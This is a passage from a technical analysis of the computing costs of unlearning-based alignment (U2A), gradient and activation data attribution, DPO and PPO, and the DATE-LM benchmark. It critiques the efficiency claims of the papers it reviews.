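Eighteen minutes is an overestimate for small sets, because it is the time for an epoch over all 4,069 examples, or about 0.27 seconds per example. If the time is proportional to set size, unlearning every example separately takes only 18 minutes in total, and the greedy search takes about 15 years. But the developer must also generate and score answers from every resulting model to measure J. At one minute per model, that adds almost three days for the single examples and seven years for the greedy search.

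Testing each example once is feasible, but the results would mostly be noise, since unlearning a single example hardly changed the model. They also would not show any overlap between examples. A greedy search accounts for overlap but can miss the best set, because it never drops an example that later choices have made redundant.

### Replacing runs with gradients

Ranking the pool by influence score takes one gradient for each of the 4,069 candidates, plus the gradient of J, which the developer averages over a sample of the model's own answers. The greedy search takes at least k gradients each time it unlearns a set of k examples, which adds up to about 1.78 billion over the whole search.

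The published version of U2A recalculates its scores as the model changes. With the maximum of ten rounds, it computes about 40,000 gradients for scoring. Unlearning 1,024 examples nine times, with one pass each, adds about 9,000. The total is roughly 50,000, and the greedy search computes about 36,000 times as many. In practice, U2A's total would be somewhat higher because the forget set grows and unlearning may take several passes.

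Feng and colleagues based this comparison on complexity analysis and never ran a greedy or exhaustive search, so nobody knows how close U2A's selection comes to what such a search would find. They could have tested this on a smaller problem by dividing the pool into ten groups of about 400 examples. A greedy search for the best five groups would have taken 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 runs, or 12 hours at 18 minutes each. Trying all 1,023 combinations of groups would have taken about 13 days on one machine. Neither test would check the choice of individual examples, but either could show whether U2A's scores identify the best groups.

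### Making the gradients manageable

A full gradient has one number per parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. All 4,069 gradients would take about 65 terabytes. U2A can avoid storing them by computing each gradient's inner product with ∇J and then discarding the gradient. But a developer who wants to trace several behaviours to the same data would rather compute the gradients once and keep them.

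Xiao and Aranguri made this practical for OLMo 2 by adapting LESS, the gradient method they compared with their own. LESS first trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model, while the original parameters stay frozen. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million parameters, but a rank-128 adapter adds the product of two thin matrices that together have 1.05 million. Xiao and Aranguri trained the adapter for four epochs on a random 5% of the preference pairs, then computed every pair's gradient with respect to only the adapter's parameters.

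They then used random projection, as RASLIK does, to compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients of all 378,341 pairs take about 6 gigabytes for each saved version of the model. Projection typically changes a cosine similarity by about 1/√8,192, or 0.011. It reduces storage and the computation needed for comparisons, but the developer still has to compute each gradient before compressing it. The adapter reduces that computation, though by less than its size suggests, because backpropagation still has to run through the whole network.

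U2A also saves time by ignoring curvature, but this saving is much smaller than the one from avoiding the greedy search. Suppose the conjugate gradient method from the 2025 version takes ten steps per round, each step covers 1,024 examples, and each example takes about as much computation as two gradients. That would add around 20,000 gradients to the roughly 5,000 that each round takes without curvature. U2A would still need over 7,000 times fewer gradients than the greedy search. A better reason to ignore curvature is that the conjugate gradient method can fail when the inner problem isn't convex, and nobody has shown that the problem is convex for a language model.

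### U2A against DPO and PPO

Feng and colleagues report the time each method takes for one epoch. U2A used more examples than DPO, so they also estimate how long DPO would take with the same number. The table gives the times in minutes.

| Model and dataset | DPO | DPO, scaled to U2A's number of examples | GA with U2A | PPO with its reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, SafeRLHF | 17 | 29 | 27 | 172 |
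| Llama 3.1, SafeRLHF | 18 | 31 | 18 | 186 |
| Llama 2, UltraFeedback | 132 | 295 | 221 | 1,068 |
| Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | 156 | 349 | 270 | 1,136 |

Feng and colleagues claim in their main text that U2A is much more efficient than DPO, but in their appendix they call the two comparable, which is closer to the truth. As run, U2A took as long as DPO in one case and about 60% to 70% longer in the other three. U2A did better only in the scaled figures, by 7% to 42%.

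The scaling also favors U2A because it matches each U2A example, which has one response, with a DPO pair, which has two. If it matched the number of responses instead, DPO would take about 14 minutes on Llama 2 with SafeRLHF, compared with 27 for U2A, and would be faster in all four cases. A developer also has no reason to give DPO more data just to match U2A, since DPO already produced fewer harmful answers than U2A when trained on 2,407 pairs.

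The times in the table cover a single epoch, and the number of epochs can differ between methods. U2A may also need up to ten rounds of scoring and unlearning. Feng and colleagues don't say how much of this work their epoch time includes, so a full U2A run could take several times as long as the time listed.

In the 2025 version, Feng and colleagues claimed that U2A cut training time by about 90% compared with PPO and DPO. They trained Llama 2 with each method until its alignment score on SafeRLHF passed 0.745. Gradient ascent with U2A took 248 seconds, which was 93% less than DPO's 3,620 seconds but only 73% less than PPO's 912. They don't define the score, but it probably isn't the reward, because the final rewards they report for PPO and DPO on the same task are negative. PPO and DPO also worked unusually badly in that version, which would have made them slow to reach any target.

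Plain gradient ascent reached the same target in 167 seconds. U2A reduced the number of updates from 142 to 46, but each took nearly five times as long, so the total time increased. Selection saved time with GradDiff and NPO, cutting GradDiff's time from 996 seconds to 71 and NPO's from 967 to 132.

### The claim of 2%

In 2023, Yao and colleagues reported that unlearning took about 2% of the computing time of the full pipeline of fine-tuning on good answers, fitting a reward model and running PPO. The figure is based on one successful unlearning run on OPT-1.3B, which has less than a fifth as many parameters as Llama 2 7B.

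The unlearning run took 2% of the pipeline's time, but it did no selection, so that figure includes no search for the best examples. A dozen runs to find suitable settings would take 24%, although PPO needs tuning too. Yao and colleagues also wrote that unlearning aligned the model better than the pipeline did, but they were comparing rates of harmful answers, and the unlearned model's rate was low because it wrote almost entirely repetitive text.

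Feng and colleagues' times show that the figure doesn't apply to U2A. One epoch of gradient ascent with U2A took 10% to 24% as long as PPO with its reward model, or 6% to 11% if PPO's time is scaled to the same number of examples. DPO took 10% to 14% as long as PPO without any scaling, so a developer can use DPO to avoid most of PPO's training time and still train on positive examples.

### Ranking 378,341 preference pairs

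Xiao and Aranguri give the cost of ranking the whole OLMo 2 preference dataset, assuming that an H100 GPU rents for $2.50 an hour.

| Ranking method | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 12 | $30 |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 128 | $320 |
| Toxicity, by a language model | none | $500 |

Xiao and Aranguri also ran the activation method on a 4090, a consumer graphics card, in 36 hours for about $10. The method is fast because each response needs only one forward pass, the calculation a model performs when reading a text. LESS uses gradients, which also require a backward pass, and averages its scores over several saved versions of the adapter. If there were four versions, one per epoch, LESS would need roughly eight to twelve times as much computation, which fits the measured ratio of nearly eleven.

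These prices don't include building the behaviour-change vector. To find the 150 prompts for it, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 candidates, with and without the added instruction, from the models before and after DPO. Taken literally, this means a language model had to judge 3.2 million answers. The toxicity ranking covered about 757,000 responses for $500. At the same price per response, judging 3.2 million would cost around $2,100, or 70 times as much as ranking the data with the vector. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so this cost applies to it too. The toxicity ranking doesn't need them, which may make it the cheapest of the three for a single behaviour.

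To trace several behaviours, the activation method can reuse the activations of the preference pairs, so ranking the pairs for another behaviour takes only a new vector and some inner products. LESS can also reuse its compressed gradients. A language model judge would have to read the whole dataset again with a new question, at a cost of perhaps another $500.

### Testing a ranking without retraining

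Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions of the leave-one-out test take hundreds of retrainings. They introduced a benchmark that compares attribution methods with less computation by measuring how well each method does a practical job, such as finding toxic training data.

Jiao and colleagues hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset. Each method uses a separate set of unsafe examples as a reference and ranks the training data by how much it contributes to unsafe behaviour. Because Jiao and colleagues know which examples they hid, they can count how many appear near the top of the ranking without retraining the model. Choosing 100 examples at random would find about one of them.

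In a harder version, the harmless data also include refusals of toxic requests. These resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style but teach the opposite behaviour, so a filter that confuses the two would delete useful safety data. The attribution methods did substantially worse on this version.

No method was consistently best across the benchmark's tasks, which also include choosing training data and tracing facts to their sources. On some tasks, simpler alternatives, such as using a language model as a classifier, matched or outperformed attribution. A developer looking for plainly toxic examples therefore has reason to try a classifier before computing gradients for every example. Attribution is more likely to be worth the computation when the harmful examples have no obvious features in common.

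The benchmark's filtering test measures whether a method can find unsafe examples, not how much removing them improves the model. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments with bad career advice, removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. When Jiao and colleagues have to train models, they limit the compute. For example, to compare ways of choosing pretraining data, they continue training from a saved checkpoint for only 200 steps, on about 100,000 examples.

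### Labels, reward models and repeated runs

Published running times usually exclude the time spent collecting labels. U2A trains only on negative examples, but Feng and colleagues took theirs from preference pairs that also included a chosen response, so building the dataset still required the positive examples that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. Collecting negatives from user reports could avoid this work, but Feng and colleagues didn't test U2A on such data.

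U2A also needs a reward model to calculate ∇J. Feng and colleagues' times for PPO include fitting a reward model, which took 74 minutes on SafeRLHF and 832 minutes on UltraFeedback. If a developer had to fit one for U2A, the total for Llama 2 on UltraFeedback would be 1,053 minutes, almost the same as PPO's 1,068. If a suitable reward model already exists, both methods can use it, and PPO takes 236 minutes to U2A's 221. On SafeRLHF, U2A is clearly faster than PPO in both cases.

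Hyperparameter search can multiply all these times. Feng and colleagues don't say how many learning rates they tried for U2A's 12 combinations of model, dataset and unlearning method. They also tested 40 combinations of data shares on SafeRLHF. At 18 minutes per epoch, one epoch of unlearning for each would take 12 hours, not counting the fine-tuning that produced each starting model. A developer with an existing model wouldn't need to choose how many bad responses to train it on, but would still have to choose how many of the available negatives to consider for unlearning.

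The last cost is checking whether the selected data caused the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri studied only one behaviour in depth because every change to the data required repeating DPO on OLMo 2. Their results cover 40 such changes. They don't give the price of a training run, but the cost of LESS allows a rough estimate. If LESS computed four gradients for each pair, one pass through the dataset took about 30 H100-hours, or $75, and an epoch of DPO should take at least as long. Training just one model for each of the 40 changes would then cost at least $3,000, a hundred times the price of the activation ranking.
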